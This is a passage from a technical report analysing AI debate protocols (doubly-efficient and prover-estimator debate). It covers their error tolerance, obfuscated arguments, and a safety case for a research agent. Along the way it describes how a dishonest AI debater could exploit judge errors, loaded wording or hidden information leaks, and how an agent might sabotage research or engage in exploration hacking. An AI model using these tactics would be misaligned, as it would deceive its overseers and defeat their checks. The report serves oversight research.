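For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance 1/(4d) is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. In the caffeine example, A estimated that 3/4 of people would see a flaw in a study. That estimate is upheld in a dispute only if the measured share is between about 74.8 and 75.2 percent. Measuring the share takes 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 19.9 million. The table gives the corresponding figures for the two contract procedures, using K = 4 for the one with 101 readers per passage.

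| Procedure | K | d | Tolerance 1/(4d) | Human answers per disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of many answers | 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| 1,000 passages, 101 readers each | 4 | 600 | 1/2,400 | 320 million |
| 1,000 passages, one reader each | 1,000 | 150,000 | 1/600,000 | 20 trillion |

A single rater spending one minute per answer would need about 166 working years to give 20 million answers. The number of answers does not grow with T, but running M in full takes at most T human answers, so with K = 1 the protocol saves human work only if M would otherwise ask more than 20 million questions. The contract procedure with 101 readers per passage needs only 101,000 answers without any debate. The proof uses a loose statistical bound, and a tighter one would reduce the 20 million to about 2 million for the same precision.

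Irving also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, and announced the result in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), where he calls the theorem fairly simple. The Lean version uses different constants from those above, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. It also makes the random choices a fixed part of the protocol, so the debaters no longer supply the numbers. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it imposes the Lipschitz condition only on the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The Lean proof covers correctness and the number of questions to the oracle, but not memory use.

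A fixed panel would greatly reduce the number of human judgements the protocol needs. If the population were 1,000 raters who each answer consistently, the judge's side could learn the exact share of yes answers by asking each rater once. But the honest debater, A, would have to predict that share very accurately. If 750 raters would say yes and A predicts 752, A is off by 0.2 percentage points. That exceeds the tolerance of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, so a dishonest B can dispute the step and win.

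The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters can query the same oracle as the judge, and so can estimate human answers as precisely as they like. A real AI system would have learned to predict people from limited data. If it is poorly calibrated on even one question that M asks, its opponent can choose that question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may know less about human judgement than the model assumes, and ask whether it would be enough for debaters to have an approximately correct oracle.

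Debaters also keep some freedom inside the tolerance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can shift every stated probability by slightly less than 1/(16d) (1/2,400 for K = 1) with almost no effect on who wins, while the shifts gradually reveal information about something outside the debate.

### The largest error counts, and the average does not

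So far, "right" has meant whatever the population would say. To find out how much human error the theorem tolerates, we have to compare the population's answers with the truth.

The Lipschitz formula allows this because O′ can be any oracle, including one that always gives the right answer R(z). Suppose M would always reach the right conclusion if R answered its questions, and at most a share ε of people are wrong on each question. When people answer instead, M reaches the right conclusion with probability above 1 − Kε. The theorem requires this probability to be above 2/3, which is true if ε is at most 1/(3K).

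For K = 1, the protocol therefore works even if a third of the population is wrong on every question, which partly answers the objection that human judgement is too noisy for debate. But it needs at least two thirds of people to be right on each question separately. Of the four models of a fallible judge, it therefore assumes the one with a small chance of error on every question.

A low average error doesn't provide this. The next table compares three populations on the same 10,000 questions.

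| Who is wrong | Average error | Largest error on one question | Limit on the change in M's output, for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of people, on every question | 1% | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| Everyone, on 100 of the questions | 1% | 100% | 100 percentage points |
| Everyone, on one of the questions | 0.01% | 100% | 100 percentage points |

A limit of 100 percentage points rules nothing out, since no probability can change by more than that. One question that everybody gets wrong is enough to make the limit useless, even if people are right about the other 9,999.

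The verdict can still be right when the limit is empty. Suppose one procedure picks one of the 10,000 questions at random and repeats the answer, while another always does this with the same question, z₀. Both have a K of about 1. In the second population, where everyone is wrong on 100 questions, the first procedure's output changes by at most 1 percentage point, but the second procedure is wrong every time if z₀ is one of those 100. The Lipschitz condition is the same for both because it depends on how wrong people are on their worst question, not on how many such questions there are. The ε-robustness of Chen and colleagues does depend on that number.

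The millions of answers that the protocol draws don't help here, because they only measure a shared misconception more accurately.

### When one persuasive proof is enough

In the protocols above, the researcher decides in advance how M will work. The 2023 paper also covers a harder kind of task, in which debater A proposes a solution and M only checks it. Complexity theorists call this solution a *witness*, written w. A claim x counts as true if there is some w that M accepts.

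In the first version of the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan for the review, including the rules for excluding bad studies. In the witness version, the researcher only asks whether caffeine improves learning, and A produces a plan, justifies each step, and carries it out. The plan and its justification are the witness, and M has a human check that every step is clearly correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems of this kind "arguably the most important for safety", because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues that it will have the desired outcome.

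The protocol needs only one extra step, in which A states w at the start. The debate then continues as before, with x and w together as the input. In Theorem 7.1, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and the honest side always wins. In Theorem 7.2, the judge's answers are random, and the probabilities are again 3/5 and 2/5. The protocol is sound because if x is false, no witness passes M's check, so B can win the debate about any witness A proposes.

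That first step is true by definition if the right answer is whatever people would accept. If truth is the standard, the step requires people to reject every flawed proof of every false claim. Suppose caffeine has no effect on learning, and A can choose among a million flawed plans that seem to show an effect. People reliably notice the flaw in 99.99 percent of them. The other 100 contain mistakes that people reliably miss, such as leaving out the students who dropped the course before the exam. A proposes one of those 100. B knows the plan is flawed, but every answer in A's transcript is the answer people would give, so B can't successfully dispute any step.

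If the researcher had picked one of the million plans at random, the error would have mattered only once in 10,000 times, but it is certain to matter when A chooses. The outcome then depends on the most persuasive flawed plan rather than the judge's average record over all flawed plans. Formally, a false claim is safe only if the largest value of P[M^O(x, w) = 1] over all w is below 1/3.

More capable debaters make this worse, because they can search through more plans. The theorem also assumes that the honest debater starts with a valid proof and can defend it efficiently, while the dishonest debater has unlimited time to look for a false proof that people will accept.

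When any single proof is enough, wrongly rejecting sound proofs does much less harm than wrongly accepting flawed ones. If people wrongly reject half of all sound plans, an honest A can predict which ones and propose one of the others. A true claim therefore fails only if people reject every sound proof of it.

A cannot exploit fresh noise in this way, because it must choose the plan before the protocol draws the raters and so cannot know which answers will be wrong. If every flawed plan has at most a 1 percent chance of passing, searching through a million of them does not raise A's chance above 1 percent. The Lipschitz condition applies to every combination of x and w, so if at most a share ε of people are wrong on any given question, the chance that M wrongly accepts a plan stays below Kε, whichever plan A picks. A bound on average error does not give this guarantee unless the average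 is over the plans that A would actually choose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the stochastic theorem only "partially addresses" flawed human judgement. They leave persistent error as an open problem, asking whether their results extend "to settings where O gives incorrect answers on some subset of queries". They suggest studying both a limited number of errors in arbitrary places and errors on a random subset of questions. Randomly placed errors are easier to handle for a procedure fixed in advance, because many of them are unlikely to fall on the questions it asks. But if A can choose its proof freely, it can still look for one that relies on those errors. A later section examines UK AISI's 2025 proposal for handling errors in arbitrary places.

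They also suggest separating randomness that belongs to a question from randomness that comes from not knowing the answer. Their present model treats the two alike. If 30 percent of raters say that a contract clause is ambiguous, the clause may be a borderline case, or it may be plainly ambiguous in a way that the other 70 percent missed. The model uses the same oracle for both cases, so the debate reaches the same verdict.

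## What is averaged in prover-estimator debate?

Doubly-efficient debate works only if debater A can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Recursive debate avoids this requirement by following a single path through the argument, but it lets a dishonest debater build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) is a recursive protocol that removes the incentive to use such arguments. It does so on average, over many top-level questions and many payoffs, and assumes that every answer from the judge is correct.

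### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trial debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

Prime numbers give an example. Let x be the product of two very large primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that x is composite, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. A dishonestly claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so B has to pick an interval at random. A then divides that interval into ten more, and so on. If x has 2,048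 bits, its smaller factor is one of about 10^308 candidates. After about 308 rounds, the judge divides x by a single number, finds a remainder and correctly accepts A's last claim, so A wins the debate even though x is composite.

A rule that rejected all such arguments would also reject honest ones. Suppose an honest A gives an argument of 100 steps, all correct, and a dishonest B claims that each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If B were right, the argument would hold only 37 percent of the time. A judge who checks one step finds it correct, but would almost always find a correct step in the debate about x too.

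Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring. Their practical examples came from physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, about 50 percent likely if the answer is wrong, and useful as a premise either way. After ten such choices, a debater with a wrong answer has about five false premises to build on. The honest arguments on the same questions were also long and fragile. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest side at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

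### The protocol, round by round

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare the problem to reviewing a pull request that puts all its logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer and even the author may not know where they are. Their protocol lets the reviewer say that bugs are likely without locating them. Debater A becomes the *prover*, who splits claims into sub-claims. Debater B becomes the *estimator*, who says how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw.

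In the rules, d is the number of splits, q is the number of sub-claims in each split, and ρ (rho) is a limit on how sensitive an argument may be.

1. A answers x with yes or no, and B states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with B's probability. If the draw matches A's answer, A receives an opening payment of 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. A bets on B's probability for the current claim: +1 if it is too low, −1 if it is too high, 0 if it is about right. A then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
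3. B assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims. With q sub-claims there are 2^q combinations.
4. The protocol draws one combination from B's distribution and applies the agreed rule for combining answers, which gives 1 (yes) or 0 (no) for the current claim. A receives the bet, times this result minus B's earlier probability, times the stake for the round. The first stake is 1/ρ^d.
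5. A chooses one sub-claim to continue with, and B's probability for it carries over. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until there have been d splits, and the stake grows by a factor of ρ each time.
6. A bets on B's probability for the leaf question, and the judge answers it. A receives the bet times the judge's answer minus B's probability, at a stake of 1.

B's payoff is always the negative of A's. Suppose B gave a claim 70 percent and A bet that this was too low. A gains 0.2 times the stake on average if B's probabilities for the sub-claims imply 90 percent, and loses the same amount if they imply 50 percent. A therefore profits only by predicting the direction in which B will contradict either its own earlier estimate or the judge.

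These are the rules in the corrected version of July 2026. Three new authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found that the main theorem of the original preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The original definition limited changes in each sub-claim's probability conditional on the answers to earlier sub-claims, while the corrected one limits changes in its overall probability.

### Why B cannot profit from lying to an honest prover

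A split is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors occur together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective, where the conclusion follows the majority. Reversing the conclusion would require overturning one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. If a random quarter of the favorable studies is wrong, each of them has a 25 percent chance of error, and the conclusion is wrong every time. The conclusion's error rate is four times that of each favorable study, so ρ is 4.

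Suppose a debate has three splits, each with ρ = 4. The right answer is yes, and A says so, but a dishonest B puts the probability at 20 percent. This lie reduces A's opening payment from 1/256 to a fifth of that on average, which leaves B about 0.003 better off. If B then tells the truth about the sub-claims, A wins the first bet. If B instead makes their probabilities fit the lie, stability implies that some sub-claim is off by at least 20 percentage points, because the conclusion is off by 80, and A continues with that sub-claim.

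| When B's estimates become truthful | Stake | Error left in the current claim | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first split | 1/64 | 80 points | 0.0125 |
| At the second split | 1/16 | At least 20 points | At least 0.0125 |
| At the third split | 1/4 | At least 5 points | At least 0.0125 |
| Never, so the judge exposes the error | 1 | At least 1.25 points | At least 0.0125 |

The error can shrink by at most a factor of 4 at each split, while the stake grows by a factor of 4. B therefore loses at least 0.0125 for a lie that saved it 0.003, no matter when the lie is exposed. The same holds if B corrects the error gradually. B's best reply is to tell the truth, which leaves A with the opening payment of 1/256, about 0.004.

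### Why a dishonest prover gains nothing on average

In the example of the composite number x, splitting into ten intervals three times gives 1,000 leaf questions. A real case would have far too many leaves to search. A claims that x is prime. B knows that it isn't and estimates the probability at 0 percent, so A gets no opening payment.

At the first split, B says that exactly one of the ten intervals holds the smaller factor and that all ten are equally likely, so B gives the claim "no factor here" a probability of 90 percent for each interval. A picks one interval and bets that 90 percent is too low. B then divides the 10 percent chance that the factor is in that interval evenly among the next ten intervals, and does the same again at the third split. These estimates are consistent, so A gains nothing on average from betting on the splits. At the leaf, B's probability for "no factor here"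 is 99.9 percent. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the judge finds no factor and A gains 0.001. In the remaining case A loses 0.999, so A's average gain at the leaf is also zero.

This average is over different numbers x, and B breaks even only over the whole collection. In any particular number, the factor has a fixed place. If A always opens the same intervals, A earns an average of 0.001 from lying about that number, however often the debate is repeated, unless it is the one number in 1,000 whose factor lies at the end of A's path.

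The general proof constructs probabilities for B that A cannot tell from the truth. In symbols, B's estimates h must satisfy

|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from the truth − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from h(x)| < δ

Here E is an average over questions x from the distribution μ, z is a set of answers to the sub-claims, and f is any test that a small program could run by consulting A's strategy. B's estimates are *indistinguishable* from the truth if replacing the true answers with B's invented ones changes the average result of every such test by less than δ.

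The search for these estimates starts with an h that gives all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. Each step finds a test that h fails and adjusts h in the direction given by that test, until h passes every test. This procedure is online gradient descent, and a standard theorem bounds the number of corrections by a constant times 2^q/δ². A's payoff in each round is one of these tests, so once h passes them all, A's bets earn at most 2δ per round on average.

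No one could carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers, which take too much computation to find. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, so one has to be found through training.

### The two theorems

Theorem 6.1 of the corrected paper puts both arguments together. It uses this notation:

- μ is the distribution that supplies the top-level questions x, each n bits long.
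- L(x) is the right answer to x, and A(x) is the prover's answer.
- V(x) is the prover's total payoff in the debate about x.
- 𝒜 is the set of strategies open to the prover, such as all neural networks of a certain size.
- γ is the share of questions on which each of the theorem's conditions may fail.
- η is an allowance for imperfect estimates. A smaller η requires a larger estimator.

*Completeness* has two conditions. First, some strategy in 𝒜 must correctly answer x and every question in its decomposition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *𝒜-provability*, and it means roughly that the AI system knows what it is talking about. Second, the decomposition must be ρ-stable at every claim that the debate might reach. If each condition holds with probability at least 1 − γ over questions from μ, there is a prover in 𝒜 such that, with probability at least 1 − 2γ over x,

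E[V(x)] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does.

*Soundness* needs neither condition. For every prover strategy in 𝒜, there is an estimator of limited size for which

E[V(x)], averaged over x from μ, ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The prover's average payoff is therefore limited by how often its answers are right. If it is right on 90 percent of questions, it can earn at most 90 percent of the opening payment, plus η.

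Theorem 6.2 turns this into a statement about trained systems. Choose a small ε and set η = ε/ρ^(d+1). Suppose training ends in an approximate equilibrium, where each debater could improve its average payoff by less than ε/ρ^(d+1). If 𝒜-provability and ρ-stability each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, then

P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

The factor of 5 comes from adding the error terms, with payoffs measured in units of 1/ρ^(d+1). An honest prover could earn at least 1 − 2ε, where the 2ε accounts for questions on which a condition fails. A prover that errs on a share e of questions earns at most 1 − e + ε against the estimator from the soundness half. The actual estimator may fall short of the best reply by ε, and the prover may fall short of its best strategy by another ε. Combining these bounds gives e < 5ε.

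The theorem's conditions are stricter than its conclusion suggests. With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 1 percent, it guarantees that fewer than 5 percent of answers are wrong, but only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. An honest prover gains 1/256 on an ordinary question and can lose about 1 on a question where a condition fails, so even rare failures can cancel its gains.

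### Averages over questions and payoffs, but not over the judge

Soundness is averaged over top-level questions drawn from μ, so a prover may profit from lying on some of them if it loses enough on others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the payoffs push the debaters towards correct answers overall, and they state that they do not prove that the judge can tell who is right on every question. They believed an average-case analysis to be necessary, but three months later Li and colleagues obtained a guarantee for every question, with a different protocol for the same class of problems.

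The theorems also average over payoffs, since the protocol draws random answers from B's distribution. The payoff in a single debate is weak evidence of who was honest. In the prime example, the liar nearly always finishes slightly ahead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a prover that is always right earns 0.0039 on average, and one that lies on a tenth of questions earns at most about 0.0035. If single payoffs typically differ from their average by 0.1, a developer would need roughly 260,000 debates to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

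The proof uses one more average. After the first round, B's estimates need to be indistinguishable from the truth only over the claims these two debaters reach, weighted by how often they reach them. If the prover starts steering debates to other claims, the old estimates have no guarantee there.

The judge appears only in the last payment, A's bet times (O(u) − p̂), where u is the piece of evidence that A presents at the leaf, O(u) is the judge's answer and p̂ is B's probability. The theorems average over x and over random draws, but O is one fixed function. Even the right answer, L(x), is defined by the proofs that O would accept. The theorems therefore do not average out a real judge's errors, which would have to stay within a payoff difference of 1/256 in the example above, and within a smaller one in a deeper debate.

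### Why the estimator has to move second

The equilibrium in Theorem 6.2 is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads and the estimator follows. The estimator must have a best response to every strategy the prover might choose, and the prover must choose the strategy that maximizes its payoff given those responses. In the approximate form, both conditions may fail by a small amount α.

An honest prover can safely commit to a strategy first, because the completeness half of the theorem holds against every estimator. The estimator has no strategy that works against every prover. Suppose one prover has memorized the factors of a few thousand composite numbers. An estimator that assigns 90 percent to "no factor here" for each of ten intervals does well against ordinary provers, but this prover picks the interval with the factor, bets that 90 percent is too high, and wins. The theorem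 therefore uses an estimator built for this particular prover, which may consult the prover's strategy while it computes its probabilities. It can find out which interval the prover would choose and adjust its estimate there. The same adjustment may be useless or harmful against a prover with a different strategy.

Under the weaker guarantee, the estimator has to keep adapting to the prover, whereas it could learn honest estimation once if that were best against every opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates for the estimator for each update of the prover, so that the prover is rewarded only for what works against a well-prepared estimator. If the prover changes faster, training may reward lies that the estimator has not yet learned to handle.

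The estimator also needs access to whatever the prover knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones. He expects that a much stronger prover could find arguments the estimator has no defense against.

### How large is the estimator?

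Soundness allows the estimator a circuit whose size is proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where every gate may consult the prover. The factor 2^(3q) comes mainly from handling all 2^q combinations of answers separately. It doesn't grow with the length n of the question, so complexity theorists treat it as a constant. It is 64 when each split has q = 2 sub-claims, and about a billion when q = 10. In Li and colleagues' example of a majority vote among 99 published papers, it would be about 10^89.

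The allowance η adds to this. With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 1 percent, 1/η² is about 655 million. For ten sub-claims per split and a question of 1,000 bits, the whole expression comes to about 6 × 10^22 consultations of the prover. The complete tree has only 1,000 leaves, so checking them all would take much less work.

The protocol is meant for deeper trees, but its advantage over exhaustive checking also depends on ρ there. Each additional split multiplies the number of leaves by q and the estimator's size by roughly ρ², because η shrinks by a factor of ρ and the size scales roughly with 1/η². The bound can therefore beat exhaustive checking only if ρ² is less than q. For ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 sub-claims per split, which makes 2^(3q) more than two quadrillion.

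Prover-estimator debate appears to need far fewer debates to catch a flaw. If B picked sub-claims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, catching one flaw would take about q^d debates, or 1,000 in the example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about ρ^d for their protocol, or 64. The judge answers one leaf question in each debate.

These sizes are all upper bounds from a general construction, and a neural network might learn good enough probabilities with far less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the estimator has to be large when ρ is constant. Until someone settles that, the claim that an honest estimator needs computation "comparable" to its opponent's is justified only as a statement about growth with n.

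### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the mathematics in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but thought the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title, which includes the word "avoiding", a bit misleading. For her the difficulty had always been completeness, because anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had wanted in 2020 to find a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, and she thought the protocol did not achieve this for their original examples.

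The stability condition shows why. Many honest arguments, such as mathematical proofs and arguments that a primality test is reliable, are *conjunctive*, meaning that every step has to be right. Suppose ten sub-claims are all true and all necessary. If B gives each one a 1 percent chance of being false, and never two at once, B's estimates imply a 10 percent chance that the conclusion is false. The error has grown tenfold, so ρ equals q. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff then falls to 1/q^(d+1), no better than it would get by picking sub-claims at random.

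Irving agreed with Barnes and said the group hoped to see more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. He and Brown-Cohen had already written in the post that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The corrected version of July 2026 kept the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem. It suggests that the debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

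Barnes's objection convincingly limits what the protocol can be used for, but it does less to weaken the soundness result. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated requires some way to decide which arguments those are. The protocol uses B's probabilities for this, while still rewarding honest provers who have stable arguments. When an honest argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it. Barnes sees two ways forward. Stable honest arguments may turn out to exist for most of what AI systems know, or a better protocol may be able to detect when the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. The second would cover the primality test, since a debater who understands the mathematics would quickly notice a false lemma.

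### When is it enough to be right on most questions?

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on a guarantee of this kind. In the sketch, an AI company uses an AI agent for research in a datacenter with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours on a task that would take a person one to two weeks, then returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacenter. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

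The sketch makes four main claims. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε. An agent with an error rate below ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to supply the second claim. The first needs separate evidence, because a model might avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce (*exploration hacking*). One proposed check that fits the Stackelberg structure well is to hold the prover fixed and keep training the estimator. If the prover's payoff hardly falls, the estimator was probably already close to its best reply.

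The third claim requires training to continue while the agent works, because the theorem's average is over μ and the questions that arise in use may come from a different distribution. The company keeps using debate to check the agent's answers and actions, and retrains it at regular intervals. This updates μ as the questions change, although the agent may make more errors between a change and the next update.

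The fourth claim requires a *low-stakes* setting, an idea from Christiano. Let c be the most that a single decision can cost and k the number of decisions before the next update. The setting is low-stakes if c · k is small compared with the total value at stake. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss over T decisions would then be at most of the order of

c · k · √T + c · ε′ · T.

The first term accounts for the time training needs to catch up and grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions. The second comes from errors that debate doesn't correct, and it grows in proportion to T. A long deployment is acceptable only if an average loss of c · ε′ per decision is acceptable.

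Even here an average can mislead, because it doesn't show how the errors are spread across runs. Buhl and colleagues suppose that sabotage takes Z bad actions within one run, and argue that the agent is unlikely to take that many. Suppose Z is 10, a run has 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1 percent, so the agent takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million has ten or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 100 bad actions in the hundredth has the same error rate, and its sabotage succeeds in 1 percent of runs. Without an assumption about how errors cluster, the average guarantees only that sabotage succeeds in at most 10 percent of runs.

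Buhl and colleagues add a check against this. A version of the model, trained to find faults, debates the finished paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps if the debates fail independently, but a guarantee averaged over papers doesn't ensure that they do, since the same paper may pass every time for the same bad reason.

In a high-stakes setting, where a few errors can do great harm, the third and fourth claims both fail. If a mistake causes a catastrophe, the company cannot undo it in the next round of training. Buhl and colleagues hope that the worst errors will be the easiest to notice, so that the remaining ones are minor, but Theorem 6.2 does not support this because it counts all errors equally.

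Their sketch also needs good human input, meaning that the human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". This limits the judge's average error, whereas Theorem 6.1 requires the judge to be right at every leaf. A company that had measured a low average error would therefore have met the safety case's assumption but not the theorem's.

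## How much judge error can prover-estimator debate survive?

Theorem 6.1 assumes a judge who is right at every leaf question. The proof also works for a judge who sometimes errs, but the guarantee weakens quickly. In the example with ρ = 4 and three splits, the prover gains 1/256 from honesty, while one wrong answer from the judge can shift the last payoff by 1. The calculations in this section add a judge's error rate to the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and are this report's own except where a source is named.

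### The price of a wrong answer

Let β be the probability that a debate ends at a leaf question that the judge gets wrong. The judge's answer affects only the last payment, so replacing a perfect judge with this one changes that payment by at most 1 in a fraction β of debates and leaves it the same in the rest. The prover's average payoff therefore changes by at most β, whatever strategies the debaters use.

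In the soundness half of the proof, a prover that answers a share e of top-level questions wrongly can earn at most (1 − e)/ρ^(d+1) + η on average. Judge error raises that limit by β₁, the error rate in debates between this prover and the estimator that the proof constructs. In the completeness half, an honest prover can count on 1/ρ^(d+1). Judge error lowers that by β₂, the error rate in debates between the honest prover and its most damaging opponent. Combining the halves as in Theorem 6.2 gives

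share of wrong answers < 5ε + (β₁ + β₂) · ρ^(d+1).

If both rates equal β and the margin is 1/256, judge error adds 512β. A judge who errs in 1 percent of debates would add 512 percentage points, which would leave no guarantee. For judge error to add at most 10 points, the judge can err in no more than one debate in 5,120.

The original 2025 preprint used different payments, and its main theorem needed the later correction, but its margin was just as delicate. It sets the depth so that an honest prover earns about 1/n, where n is the length of the question in bits. With ε = 0.1 and a stability parameter of 1/2, shifting the sub-claims' probabilities by less than 0.1 shifts the conclusion's by less than 0.05. The reward ratio is then 1/80, so each payment is 1/80 of the next. At depth 2, the opening payment is 1/80³, or 1/512,000, which corresponds to a 512,000-bit (64-kilobyte) question.

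In that version, judge error can raise the share of wrong answers by as much as 2βn. Keeping this added term near 0.1 requires a β of about one in ten million. For this ε, the preprint guaranteed only 1 − 4ε, or 60 percent, right answers even without judge error. The added term lowers the guarantee to 50 percent, which a coin toss would match on yes-or-no questions.

| Settings | Honest prover's margin | Judge error that adds 10 percentage points |
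|---|---|---|
| Corrected version, ρ = 4, 3 splits | 1/256 | 1 in 5,120 |
| Corrected version, ρ = 4, 6 splits | 1/16,384 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Corrected version, ρ = 4, 9 splits | 1/1,048,576 | 1 in 21 million |
| Original preprint, ε = 0.1, depth 2 | 1/512,000 | 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume that every error helps the wrong side. Fresh noise at a known, constant rate is much easier to handle. Suppose the judge gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time on every leaf question. The protocol could then count a "yes" as 1.125 and a "no" as −0.125, instead of 1 and 0. The average count is 1 when the right answer is yes and 0 when it is no, so the noise doesn't affect average payoffs.

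But the correction has to be very precise. If the judge's error rate on some kind of question is 11 percent instead of 10, the average count is off by 0.0125, more than three times the honest prover's 1/256. A developer would need to know the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point for every kind of question the debaters might raise.

### An opponent who chooses the leaf

The rate β₂ is harder to determine than β₁ because it has to cover every estimator an honest prover might face. The honest prover continues with the sub-claim that B estimated least accurately, so B can steer the debate by choosing which sub-claims to misestimate.

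Suppose a debate tree has three levels of splits, each dividing a claim into ten sub-claims, so it ends in 1,000 leaf questions. A claim is true exactly when most of its sub-claims are, and every claim in the tree is true. The judge is right about 999 of the leaf questions but always answers "no" to the remaining one. B truthfully puts every sub-claim at 100 percent, except those on the path to that leaf, which it puts at 80 percent.

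The honest prover follows the path because B's largest errors are there. It gains about 0.004 at the opening, then 0.0125 and 0.05 by pointing out B's inconsistencies at the second and third splits. At the leaf, it bets that 80 percent is too low, but the judge says no and the prover loses 0.8. Its total is about −0.73, even though it always told the truth and the judge is right on 99.9 percent of the leaves. Against this opponent, β₂ is 1.

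A prover that knew about the judge's mistake could decline the last bet, but the honest strategy in the proof bets on the truth. A developer can't fix the distribution that β₂ depends on in advance, because a different estimator would lead the same honest prover to different leaves. A low error rate in debates during training therefore doesn't bound β₂.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes a person checking the claims of a single AI system and gives guarantees that allow for human error. Anyone applying these guarantees must supply two limits for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A limit on human error could play the same role in prover-estimator debate, but it would have to hold at every leaf an opponent could reach.

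### Treating the judge's answers as the truth

Defining the right answer as whatever follows from the judge's own answers removes the need for β. The theorems then hold unchanged, but any answer that follows from the judge's mistakes also counts as right.

By this count, the protocol can tolerate much more judge error. In the tree with 1,000 leaves, the judge's one mistake has no effect on the top-level answer, because the other nine sub-claims in its group still support the claim above. Overturning a claim takes five false sub-claims, so overturning the top-level claim takes 5³, or 125, wrong leaves in the right places. The tree would therefore still give the true answer if the judge were wrong about any 124 of the leaf questions.

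The redefinition is probably closer to what training would produce. An estimator that keeps losing bets at the same leaf has a reason to predict the judge's answer there instead of the true one, and then to adjust its earlier estimates to match. The prover would then earn its opening reward by agreeing with the judge's version of the truth. The theorem doesn't show whether that version is correct, which depends on the judge and the tree.

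The redefinition also requires the judge's answers to support only one conclusion. The theorems cover questions for which the judge would accept a proof of "yes" or a proof of "no", but never both. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner raised the problem of people who always find negatively worded claims improbable and positively worded ones probable. The prover writes the sub-claims, so it can choose their wording after B has committed to an estimate and force B to contradict either the judge or itself.

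A prover could earn a lot this way in the running example. Suppose that before the third split, where the stake is 1/4, B has given the current claim a probability p of at least one half. The prover bets that p is too high and words the leaf questions so that the judge will say no. If B lowers its estimates to match, it loses p/4, which is at least 1/8. If it doesn't, it loses more at the leaf, where the stake is 1. When p is below one half, the prover bets that p is too low and words the questions so that the judge will say yes. In both cases the prover earns at least 1/8, which is 32 times what an honest prover earns for a right answer about x, so training would reward loaded wording far more than correct answers.

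Irving replied that systematic human bias can make the computation unsafe even if every branch is explored, regardless of what debate training produces. He called this a big issue and hoped that some protocols could address part of it by tolerating certain kinds of systematic error. He was particularly concerned about organizations that plan to use such oversight for automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

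### Many pieces of evidence for each judgement

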